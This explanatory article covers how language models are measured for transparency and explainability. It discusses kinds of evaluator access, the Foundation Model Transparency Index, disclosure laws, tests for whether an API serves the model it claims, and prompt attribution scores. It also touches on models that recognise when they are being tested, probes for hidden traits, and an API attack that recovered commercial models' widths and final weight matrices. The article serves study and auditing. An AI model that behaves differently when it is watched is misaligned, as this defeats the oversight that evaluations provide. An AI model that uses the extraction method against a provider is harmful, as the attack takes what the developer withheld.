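# Transparency and explainability metrics for language models: what outside access and internal access can measure

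## Kinds of access and what counts as a measure

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts a very large body of writing well. The finished model answers a prompt one word fragment at a time. Nobody writes out the rules it follows, so people who buy, regulate or study these models use transparency and explainability metrics to try to measure how much outsiders can learn about a model and how well anyone can explain a given answer. Some metrics count the facts a company has published about its model, some record how answers change when the prompt changes, and others require access to the numbers inside the model while it runs.

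The metrics an evaluator can compute depend on their access to the model. An evaluator here is anyone who measures a model, inside or outside the company that built it. Outside evaluators usually have little access to the leading commercial models. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) reported in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that voluntary external audits of such models had, as far as was publicly known, mainly analysed inputs and outputs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found some improvement in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, chiefly in access to models' written reasoning and in the time allowed, but still called evaluators' access limited and inconsistent.

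### What happens to one prompt

Suppose a user sends "The capital of Australia is" to a company's hosted model through its API, the interface programs use to send requests. The company may first add a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, and may run an input filter that blocks dangerous requests. The user typically sees neither. A refusal may come from the model or from the filter, and Casper and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can only send queries cannot study the two separately.

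Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The user knows the text and can often look up how it splits, but the vectors stay on the company's servers.

Next the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer does two things. Its attention step lets each token's vector take in information from the tokens before it, so that the vector at "is" can come to carry something about "capital" and "Australia". A feed-forward step then transforms each vector on its own. Both steps add their result to the vector they received:

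new vector = old vector + attention result + feed-forward result

An activation is the vector a model computes at a given layer and token. Someone who holds the weights and runs the model can record every activation, or overwrite one and let the run continue. They can also compute a gradient, which is the rate at which an output changes when an input, activation or weight changes slightly. The user of the hosted model has no access to activations or gradients.

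After the last layer, the model turns the final token's activation into one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax converts the logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, and higher values make the distribution flatter. With T = 1 and a vocabulary of only three words, logits of 5 for "Canberra", 3 for "Sydney" and 1 for "Melbourne" give probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, so it is about −0.14 for "Canberra" and −2.14 for "Sydney".

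Some APIs expose this step. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes a request option that returns the log-probability of each output token, along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. Another option adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's logit before sampling; −100 bans the token and 100 forces it.

Finally, the system draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process for the next token. A user without log-probabilities sees only the tokens drawn. If that user estimates the probability of "Sydney", 0.117, from 100 repeated requests, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, whereas a log-probability gives the figure in one request. Charnock and colleagues list needing fewer requests among the benefits of deeper access.

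Reasoning models complicate the picture. They write a chain of thought, often long, before the answer, and produce it token by token in the same loop. The raw chain of thought (the unedited text, as opposed to a summary for users) is therefore sampled output like any other, which the company may or may not pass on. It also changes what a log-probability means. The probability of an answer is now a sum over all the chains of thought c that the model might have written:

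P(answer) = Σ P(c) × P(answer given c)

The log-probability of the answer's tokens reflects only the one chain of thought that the model wrote, so the evaluator must return to repeated sampling.

### Four kinds of access

The usual names for kinds of access come from security and software testing. Casper and colleagues applied them to AI audits and added new terms. Most later papers start from their scheme.

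*Black-box access* is the ability only to send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should have at least this much access, because queries yield concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. That argument holds only if the model behaves the same way when tested as it does in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, casts some doubt on this.

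*Grey-box access* adds some intermediate information, usually token probabilities. A company could also release other information, such as a few activations, so the term covers many levels of access.

*White-box access* lets an evaluator see and change the model's weights, activations and gradients. This includes fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto" white-box access, where an evaluator can run any such procedure remotely but cannot copy the weights. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents a working service of roughly this kind for models whose weights are already public. Its software lets researchers run experiments on the internals of very large models hosted elsewhere. The service does not cover closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, though its developers consider that technically feasible if the companies took part.

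*Documentation access* is access to information about how a model was built, tested and deployed. Casper and colleagues call it outside-the-box access and include source code, training data and internal evaluation findings. It can range from a short model card (a public summary sheet) to complete training records.

The first three kinds of access can be ranked from weak to strong, but documentation access does not fit the ranking. The table condenses Casper and colleagues' comparison of which techniques each kind of access permits. In the table, an attack is an input designed to make a model fail.

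| Technique | Black-box | Grey-box (token probabilities) | White-box | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Attacks guided by token probabilities | no | yes | yes | no |
| Gradients, study of activations, fine-tuning | no | no | yes | no |
| Study of training data, methods and source code | no | no | no | yes |

A student who downloads an open-weight model can compute any gradient without necessarily knowing what text the developer trained it on. A regulator with the complete training records can trace a harmful ability to a dataset but may be unable to run a test prompt. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* proposes ordering kinds of access by how close an auditor is to being able to rebuild the system from scratch, and notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. This ordering is a reasonable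 rough guide to strength, but it could rank the student and the regulator equally even though they have access to entirely different things.

The access an evaluator needs also depends on the question. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, which combined a review of earlier research with interviews of AI researchers, found that the access required varies greatly across research areas. Charnock and colleagues treat model access, information about the model and evaluation time as separate dimensions, then combine them into three proposed access levels for external evaluators.

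Authors also draw the lines in different places. Charnock and colleagues classify the raw chain of thought as black-box access and fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classifies the chain of thought as grey-box and custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box, along with training data. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an incident, white-box access includes the training data, and grey-box access means the logs, system prompts and tool-use records that a business deploying someone else's model would hold, without the weights. Two "grey-box" evaluations may therefore have no data in common, so a reader of any such result should look for the list of what the evaluator had.

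### Between the chat window and the weights

A researcher might want several kinds of access that fall between ordinary chat and having the full weights. Most of these are not available to the public on current commercial models.

The most important kind of access is to the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the company's guide to its Claude models, explains that the API never returns it. Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and the newest Claude models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says the company encrypts the reasoning to hinder distillation, the training of a rival model on Claude's output. OpenAI charges for the reasoning tokens of its hosted models but does not show them. However, OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how anyone who hosts the company's open-weight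 gpt-oss models can return the raw text. The company that makes a model can also show the raw text privately to chosen evaluators, as has happened in some recent evaluations. A score computed on a summary instead of the raw text partly measures the model that wrote the summary.

Prefilling means writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. An evaluator can use it to make a model begin with a particular answer and then see what justification follows. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* once recommended the technique to developers for steering format and style. The API now rejects it for Claude 4.6 and later models.

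Providers have restricted other controls too. Current Claude models accept only the default temperature. Users cannot switch reasoning off in Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models, so they cannot compare answers with and without it. Log-probabilities are not always available either. In a developer forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a programmer quotes the error message expected from the GPT-5 series, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." A method that researchers ran through a public API in 2023 or 2024 may therefore now run only on open-weight models or inside the company that developed the model.

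### Transparency, explainability and faithfulness

Transparency concerns what people can know about a model and its maker, including the training data, the tests, the known faults and the rules for its use. Explainability concerns why the model produced a given output. A high score on one is poor evidence about the other. A developer could publish its data, code and weights and still be unable to explain why the model gave one user a wrong answer, while a secretive company could trace the same error to a particular cause and tell nobody.

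An explanation can also read well but omit something that influenced the model's answer. For example, a hospital model might receive a patient's record that includes a senior doctor's guess of pneumonia. The model answers "pneumonia" and cites the patient's fever, cough and crackling lungs, which are all in the record and are all sound reasons for the diagnosis. But if someone deletes the doctor's guess, which the explanation never mentioned, the model answers "bronchitis" instead.

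That explanation is plausible, meaning that it convinces a reader, but it lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what caused the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) gives an example from medical decision support, where a doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation without checking it may give the wrong treatment. The paper argues that the way developers train language models and most evaluations of the models' explanations both favour plausibility. Laws and the standards that support them tend to call for faithfulness. Casper and colleagues cite a report by NIST, the US standards institute, which calls for an explanation that "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output".

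Plausibility is easier to measure than faithfulness because an evaluator can ask readers to judge it. Nobody can look up the true cause of an output, so every test of faithfulness is a proxy that rests on its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that verdicts from these tests can differ across tasks and models. Whether the tests are valid remains an open question.

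### What a measure needs

A number counts as a measure if it has a defined quantity, a procedure that others can repeat, a baseline, and some check that it tracks what it is named for (the part most often missing).

Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. Queries can turn up cases of pandering, but failing to find any proves little. With access to the model's activations, the auditor could train a probe, a small classifier, to predict from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the probe cannot do this, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander on this basis.

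The quantity measured is how well the probe separates the two groups of users. The procedure must fix the prompts, the layer, the token and the type of classifier, and score the probe on conversations it was not trained on. One baseline is guessing, and a more demanding one is a classifier given only the words of the prompt, since a probe that does no better may have learned only the vocabulary of the two groups. To check the measure, the auditor could use planted-behaviour models, which researchers have trained to have a hidden trait, and test whether the score distinguishes models that pander to users from those that don't.

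The example might well fail that check. If a user states a political view outright, a capable model very probably represents it somewhere, so the probe would succeed whether or not the model panders. A failed probe is also ambiguous, since the classifier may have been too simple to find the representation.

Many of the scores for probes and other detectors are AUROCs, or areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of positive cases that a detector catches against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half.

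AUROC = P(positive scores higher) + ½ P(tie)

Suppose a probe scores three conversations with conservative users at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two with liberal users at 0.6 and 0.2. Pairing each conservative user's conversation with each liberal user's gives six pairs. The conservative user's conversation scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means the probe tends to score the liberal users' conversations higher.

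AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks cases, so it needs no threshold and is unaffected by how common the positive cases are. This makes it convenient for comparing detectors, but it can mislead about how useful they are in practice. For example, a detector that catches 90% of bad conversations and wrongly flags 5% of good ones has an AUROC of about 0.98 if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. In a set of 100,000 conversations of which 100 are bad, it would catch 90 of the bad ones but also flag 4,995 harmless ones, so fewer than 2 in 100 alarms would be real. An evaluator who plans to act on the alarms needs to know the share of bad cases caught at a fixed, low rate of false alarms, which AUROC alone does not give.

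## Scoring what developers disclose and checking it through queries

The easiest way to measure a developer's transparency is to list the facts it ought to publish and count how many can be found, which requires no access to the model. The best-known score of this kind is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a group of researchers centred at Stanford University has produced three times since 2023. Foundation models are general-purpose models that other products build on, so the index covers an image generator, Midjourney, as well as language models.

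### From documents to a score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. The indicators concern each company's flagship model at the time, such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek's R1. The 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, including data, paid human work, computing power, energy and money. The 30 model indicators cover its design, abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The 36 downstream indicators cover who uses it, the rules for its use and what the company does when something goes wrong.

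Every indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. For one upstream indicator, companies must list their five largest sources of licensed training data. Companies had disclosed nothing on several topics in earlier editions, so the team narrowed some questions to a top five. A company can also earn a point by explaining why it lacks a fact. If it rents computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it gets the point for saying so and naming the computers' owner.

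The team asked 23 companies to write a report answering all 100 indicators, and seven did. For six others (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the team wrote the reports itself from company websites, model cards, papers, code repositories and regulatory filings. An AI agent running on Claude 4 searched the same kinds of sources in parallel. For the average company, the agent found extra information on 13 indicators and missed information the team had found on 8. It did best on downstream facts scattered across many web pages and worst on upstream facts within a long technical document. It also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, so experts had to check what it found.

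Two team members then separately scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the pairs and settled the other 138 by discussion. That agreement is good but less impressive than it sounds. Most of the initial answers were "no", so two people awarding points at random, at the same overall rate, would have agreed on about 57%.

Finally, the companies saw their draft scores and had a week to give a first response. Many then exchanged long emails with the team or held meetings. *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, a post that introduced the first edition, reports that all ten companies responded to their scores in 2023 and eight contested them. In 2025, the average company clarified, corrected or added to its disclosures on about 19 indicators. The average score rose by 9.7 points between the draft and the final version, which is nearly a quarter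 of the final average. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that a company's score depends considerably on the effort it puts into the exercise.

### Why the average fell in 2025

Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) reported an average of 58 out of 100 across 14 developers in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*. In 2025 the average across 13 companies was 40.69, which the 2025 paper's abstract gives as 40. Meta and Mistral had the largest drops. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14.

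| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Index team |
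| Midjourney | – | 14 | Index team |
| xAI | – | 14 | Index team |

The scores suggest only a modest increase in the industry's secrecy within a year. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49. The other 11 points of the 17-point drop come from a change in the list of companies. Five developers that had averaged about 63 left the index, and four that averaged about 22 joined it.

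Even the six-point fall is partly due to changes in the indicators rather than in developers' conduct. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were revised and 9 were unchanged. Some of the revised ones are much stricter. A developer could once earn a point with a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities that it specifically trained the model for in the later stages of training. A company that published the same kinds of facts in both years could therefore have lost points. Wan and colleagues do not estimate how much the changed indicators lowered scores, and nobody can work that out from the totals.

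The nine unchanged indicators allow a fairer comparison, and on these Wan and colleagues found clear cases of companies that stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens) but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider. Meta still named the type of chip it trained on but no longer said how many it used. These are real changes in conduct, but we can infer little about the other 91 indicators from a few examples on nine.

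Meta's overall loss of 29 points is hard to attribute to method alone. Meta wrote its own report in both years, so a change of author cannot explain the loss. It also published no technical report for Llama 4 and dropped the account of permitted and forbidden behaviours that it had given for Llama 2. The cause of Mistral's fall is less clear, because the company wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. Its score in the upstream domain alone fell by 15 points, to zero.

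In 2025, the reports that companies wrote averaged 54 points and those that the team wrote averaged 25. One reason is that a company can put new facts into its own report, whereas the team can only use what is already public. The companies that declined to write a report also seem to be less open in general. On six indicators that depend on public information, such as terms of use or a change log, they averaged 3.5 points, compared with 4.6 for the others.

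The drop in participation may be better evidence of a change in attitude than the drop in scores, since it does not depend on how any indicator is worded. According to the project's own summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to write a report in 2024 and 30% did in 2025. The team contacted a different set of companies in 2025, but participation also fell among the nine that appear in both editions, from nine to seven.

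The kinds of information that companies leave out have stayed fairly stable. In 2025, companies earned on average 27% of the available upstream points, 46% of the model points and 49% of the downstream points. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data. Twelve of the 13 companies published scores from tests of their models' abilities, but only two released the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat the tests. None reported how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which a reader needs to know to tell ability from memorisation.

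### Open weights without openness

Anyone can download and run the flagship models of DeepSeek and Alibaba, yet the two companies scored only 32 and 26. Both earned 75% of the points for basic information about the model, and both disclosed the size of their training data. However, DeepSeek earned no points for disclosures about usage, impact, monitoring after release or safeguards for businesses that build on its model, and Alibaba earned none for disclosures about risks.

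The five companies with open weights averaged 50 points and the eight with closed weights averaged 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the open group's lead. The other three open-weight companies, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30. One closed-weight company, Writer, scored 72.

The scores of the two Chinese companies may be somewhat too low. The team wrote both companies' reports, and Wan and colleagues say they may have missed material even though a Chinese speaker did an extra search. They also note that some indicators may reflect American or Western ideas of oversight. Even so, the gap between openness and transparency is not surprising, because a file of weights doesn't include a list of data suppliers or the number of users.

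### Letting language models do the scoring

The 2025 edition took its team a year. There are many model cards, and the system cards that companies publish with leading models can be very long, so researchers have tried to automate the work.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes a pipeline that starts from a standard template. For each section of the template, software writes search queries and collects the documentation that a web search service returns. Three language models then read this evidence separately and label the section "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent". The pipeline uses the majority label for each section and calculates the assessed model's overall rating as a weighted sum over the sections. Unlike the Stanford index's yes-or-no scoring, the three labels distinguish a vague remark from a specific one.

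Voting reduces errors only when the judges make different mistakes. If three judges each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. In this pipeline, though, all three judges read the same search results. If the search misses the document that holds the answer, all three are likely to label the section "absent", so their agreement isn't evidence that the developer failed to disclose the information.

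Other software writes the documentation. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) presents two tools, one that rearranges existing model cards into a standard template and another that writes new cards from the files in a model's repository. For 48 models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over half of the generated cards were fully correct, and most of the errors in the rest were minor. This could help with the many models that have no card, but it also makes points for documentation easier to earn. When one language model fills in the template and others grade the result for detail, a high score may show only that the text is fluent and complete.

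### What the law requires developers to disclose

The index relies on voluntary disclosure, but legislators have begun to make some disclosures compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, with an exemption for open-source models that do not pose a systemic risk. One way providers can show that they comply is to sign a Code of Practice, which includes a Model Documentation Form. Providers use the form to record the model's size, architecture, release date, licence and intended uses. They also record how they designed the training, where the data came from, how they cleaned it, and how much computation and energy training took.

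Many of these items match indicators on which companies score badly. But the form will not necessarily raise anyone's score, because the public does not see the answers. Some go to businesses that build on the model. The rest go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities when they ask. Wan and colleagues accordingly say that the Act demands little public transparency from these developers, although the Code encourages signatories to consider publishing what they document. (One of the index's leaders, Rishi Bommasani, was also among the Code's authors.)

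By contrast, every provider must publish the Act's training-data summary, whether or not it signs the Code. Under the AI Office's template, providers must name the main public datasets and state whether they licensed data and whether they used their customers' data or synthetic data. They must also list the web domains from which they scraped the most content, generally the top 10%. Other answers can be very coarse. For example, a provider can report the amount of training text by ticking a band that runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Wan and colleagues aligned their data indicators with this template and expected the requirement to raise scores from 2026.

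American state laws concentrate on catastrophic risk. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and managing such risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that covers its intended uses and restrictions, summarises their risk assessments and describes how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to publish their data sources, labour practices or energy use. Illinois will go further than both by requiring independent audits from 2028.

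Unlike the index, SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The state can therefore penalise a large developer for what it publishes as well as what it leaves out.

### Disclosure is not truth

The main objection to documentation scores is that they count statements whether or not they are true. A company could earn the point for energy use by inventing a figure, but not by declining to answer. Catching a misstatement usually requires inside access, which METR, an independent evaluator, had when it found that an Anthropic risk report had understated how much the company's progress had accelerated.

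The most detailed criticism came within weeks of the first edition. In *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, a post on the blog of EleutherAI, a group that builds open language models, Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023) argued that the index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. GPT-4 received 48 points in 2023, including half the points for methods and for basic facts about the model, although the critics thought OpenAI had disclosed nothing substantial about how it made GPT-4. They counted only 3 points out of 100 for releasing the weights and the training data, which they consider the most fundamental kinds of transparency.

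They also objected to giving points for writing about risks. They argued that a gun company does not become more transparent by handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries. In their view, the index was close to a "pay-to-win game", since a large company can hire people to write a paragraph for every indicator and a small research group can't. According to the index itself, a developer could reach 82 points by copying the best existing practice on each indicator.

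The critics' main example was BLOOM-Z, an open research model. It lost points for not disclosing who owned the computers used in training, although its paper includes this information, and for lacking policies that make sense only for a hosted service. The critics gave it 85 points, compared with 53 in the index. They acknowledge that they had worked on the model or belonged to institutions that did, so their total may be generous. But overlooking the information in the paper was an error, and it shows that a documentation score can depend on where the scorers look.

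The index team answered some of these points in messages that the critics quote. The team said that releasing weights helps a developer on six indicators, and that a developer would also receive points for stating that it does not store or sell user data. Neither answer is very strong, because GPT-4, whose weights are secret, had earned five of those six points, and researchers may never think to deny doing something they had no reason to do.

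In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues accept that companies can game such a score and can use transparency to deflect scrutiny, and that disclosure does not amount to responsible behaviour. They defend requiring explicit statements by arguing that anyone can then repeat the scoring without guessing what a company meant. They also admit that they had been generous with points and might award them more strictly.

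The 2025 edition set a stricter standard. The team now calls an evaluation reproducible only if the developer releases its code and prompts, and new indicators cover overlap between training and test data. Nathan Lambert, the critique's first author, was one of the outside reviewers of the new indicators. These changes address much of the complaint about usefulness, but they do much less to establish whether disclosures are true, because the team still scores what companies say.

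### Checking which model is answering

An evaluator with black-box access can test some disclosures directly by rerunning a published benchmark, trying requests that the company says its model refuses, or comparing answers before and after a date in the change log. Researchers have also developed a more formal test of whether an API serves the model that its provider names. Bommasani and colleagues, who relied on documents, noted that they had no way to verify this.

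Many companies rent out access to open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, and they may change the models without telling users. Running a model is expensive, and a provider can save money through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and slightly changes the model's output. It may also add a watermark (a statistical pattern that identifies the text as machine-made) or make a mistake in the sampling settings. The 2025 index has an indicator for disclosing quantization, but it again relies on the company's own statement.

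Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the question as a two-sample test. The evaluator sends the same set of prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, with the same sampling settings, and collects several answers from each. The null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same probability distribution. The test statistic estimates a distance between the two distributions, the maximum mean discrepancy:

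MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two answers from the trusted copy to one prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the API to that prompt, and E is an average over answers and prompts. The function k measures how similar two answers are, and the version that worked best counts the positions at which both have the same token. If the models are identical, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, and the expression is zero.

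For a prompt with a one-word answer, the trusted copy might return "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" 10%, while the API returns them 60% and 40% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two answers from the API match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each source matches with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The MMD is therefore 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18.

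With a limited sample, the estimate will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. To see how large it can get by chance, the evaluator can pool all the answers, shuffle them into two groups and recompute the statistic, repeating this many times. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the difference is significant at the 5% level. The evaluator can also draw repeated pairs of samples from the trusted copy, as Gao and colleagues did in their simulations.

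Counting matching positions is crude enough to miss some differences between models. Suppose one model answers "hot tea" half the time and "cold milk" the other half, while a second answers "hot milk" and "cold tea" equally often. Both models use each word equally often at each position, so the MMD is zero even though they never give the same answer. A stricter k that counts only full matches would separate the two, but it needs far more samples because long answers almost never match in full.

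Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, which is the chance that it reports a difference when there is one. They asked five models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages, with answers of up to 50 tokens. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 from each source, the median power against quantization and watermarking was 77.4%. Power was much lower against fp16, a mild and very common reduction in precision. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were code and the test prompts were Wikipedia text. Replacing the model with a different one was the easiest change to detect. Power was 100% except between members of the Llama family, where it was about 75% for some pairs.

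They then audited 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular Llama model from a particular provider, in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision weights and the fp16 version, at the 1% level, in at least five of ten repeated tests. Eleven of the 31 failed. The provider Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Only two of the nine providers had disclosed any change that would alter outputs. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

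A failed test shows that the outputs differ, but not why or whether users are worse off. On a set of programming problems, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy gaps between versions of a model. Percy Liang, one of the authors, co-founded Together AI, a provider that passed every test in the audit. The paper discloses this and says that the team shared no results with any provider before publication.

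*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later tried the same test on smaller models under quantization, with less success. The test's power was below 0.2 and usually close to 0.05, which is what a test that ignored the data would achieve at a 5% significance level. The paper also found large distances between copies of the same model running on different software, even at a reputable provider, so an innocent engineering difference can look like substitution. A dishonest provider could also make substitution harder to detect by sending only some requests to a cheaper model.

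*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the API. The evaluator samples many answers, typically 100, from a local copy of the model and ranks the API's answer among them by the local model's log-probabilities. If the two models match, every rank is equally likely, so an excess of high or low ranks suggests a substitution.

Both tests need a trusted reference. For an open-weight model, an evaluator with enough hardware can download one. Outsiders have no such reference for a closed model such as GPT or Claude. The best they can do is save answers from the API and compare them with later ones, which can reveal an unannounced change but not whether the model was the right one to begin with. To check that, an evaluator would need a verified sample from the developer or someone else who holds the weights.

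### Inferring a hidden model's width

Queries can occasionally reveal a fact the developer has chosen not to publish. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used log-probabilities to find the width of several commercial models (the number of values in each activation vector).

The method relies on the model's last step, which computes the logits by multiplying the final activation by a fixed table of numbers. In a model with a width of two and a vocabulary of three words, each of the three logits is a fixed mixture of the two numbers in the final activation. The logits for many prompts, plotted as points in three-dimensional space, therefore all lie on one plane, and the plane's two dimensions match the model's width. The same argument applies to a real model, which may have a width of several thousand and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. An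 evaluator can find the width by collecting the logits for enough prompts and counting the independent directions they span.

APIs showed log-probabilities for only a few top tokens at a time, but some also let users adjust a chosen token's logit, and the researchers combined the two features to work out the rest. For under $20, they found that OpenAI's older Ada and Babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048, and recovered the full final weight matrix of each. They also determined GPT-3.5 Turbo's width but did not publish it, and estimated that recovering its full matrix would cost less than $2,000.

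The researchers told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the method harder to use. The defences the paper discusses include limiting how users can combine log-probabilities with adjustments to logits. Such limits also deprive honest evaluators of a way to check a company's claims about its model's design. OpenAI received no points for model information in the 2025 index, so it had no published figure to check. Width alone is also a modest finding, because it does not reveal the number of layers, which is needed to work out the model's total size.

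### What queries cannot check

Suppose two companies train models with identical weights. One licensed its books, paid its data workers well and used hydroelectric power, while the other used pirated books, underpaid its workers and burned coal. Both models give the same distribution of answers to every prompt, so an evaluator can't tell the companies apart by testing outputs, however many queries they send.

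Nearly all the upstream indicators concern facts of this kind, including the computation and energy used in training, the cost, the location and pay of data workers, and the terms of data licences. Several downstream indicators also concern such facts, including how many people use the model, which governments have bought it and whether the company protects whistleblowers. To check these claims, an evaluator needs contracts, payroll records, electricity bills or server logs, and some assurance that they are genuine. Membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to infer whether its training data included a particular text, might suggest that a developer used a certain book, but it cannot show whether the developer paid for it.

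## Attributing an answer to parts of the prompt

Queries can still reveal a good deal about why a model gave a particular answer. The basic experiment is to change part of the prompt and see how the answer changes. For example, assistants that search the web put the pages they find into the prompt, and a user may want to know which of those pages produced a surprising claim. An attribution gives each page, passage or sentence a score for its contribution to the claim.

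*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the sources that caused a statement (contributive attribution) from the sources that support it (corroborative attribution). The citations that chatbots attach to their answers are meant to identify supporting sources, while experiments on the prompt are meant to identify causes. If a model misreads a sentence in the prompt and states something false as a result, the misread sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it.

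### A worked example with three passages

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened, and the prompt includes three passages. Without them, the model assigns equal probability to 1931 and 1932. Passage A is a letter in which an engineer gives the year as 1932. Passage B is an encyclopedia entry with the same date. Passage C mentions no date but says that the engineer organised the opening ceremony.

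The evaluator asks the question with every possible set of passages and records v, the log-odds of the answer "1932". If the model gives that answer with probability p, then v = log(p / (1 − p)). Values of 0, 2 and 3 correspond to probabilities of about 50%, 88% and 95%.

| Passages in the prompt | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

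The leave-one-out score of a passage is the fall in v when the evaluator removes that passage and keeps the others. With N for the full set of passages:

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Passages A and C each score 3 − 2 = 1, and passage B scores 3 − 3 = 0.

These scores correctly predict the effect of removing any one passage, but they can mislead readers about which passages support the answer. Passage B scores zero because A already supplies the date, even though B alone can raise the probability from 50% to 88%. Passage C contains no date but gets as much credit as A. If the prompt had contained only A and B, both would have scored zero, as if the model had ignored the prompt. This is a serious weakness for search results, where several pages often repeat the same fact.

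The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, deals with redundancy by averaging over situations. Imagine adding the passages to the prompt one at a time in a random order. A passage's Shapley value is the average rise in v at the moment it arrives:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of passages that excludes i, and n is the total number of passages. The factor with the factorials is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the passages in S come before i.

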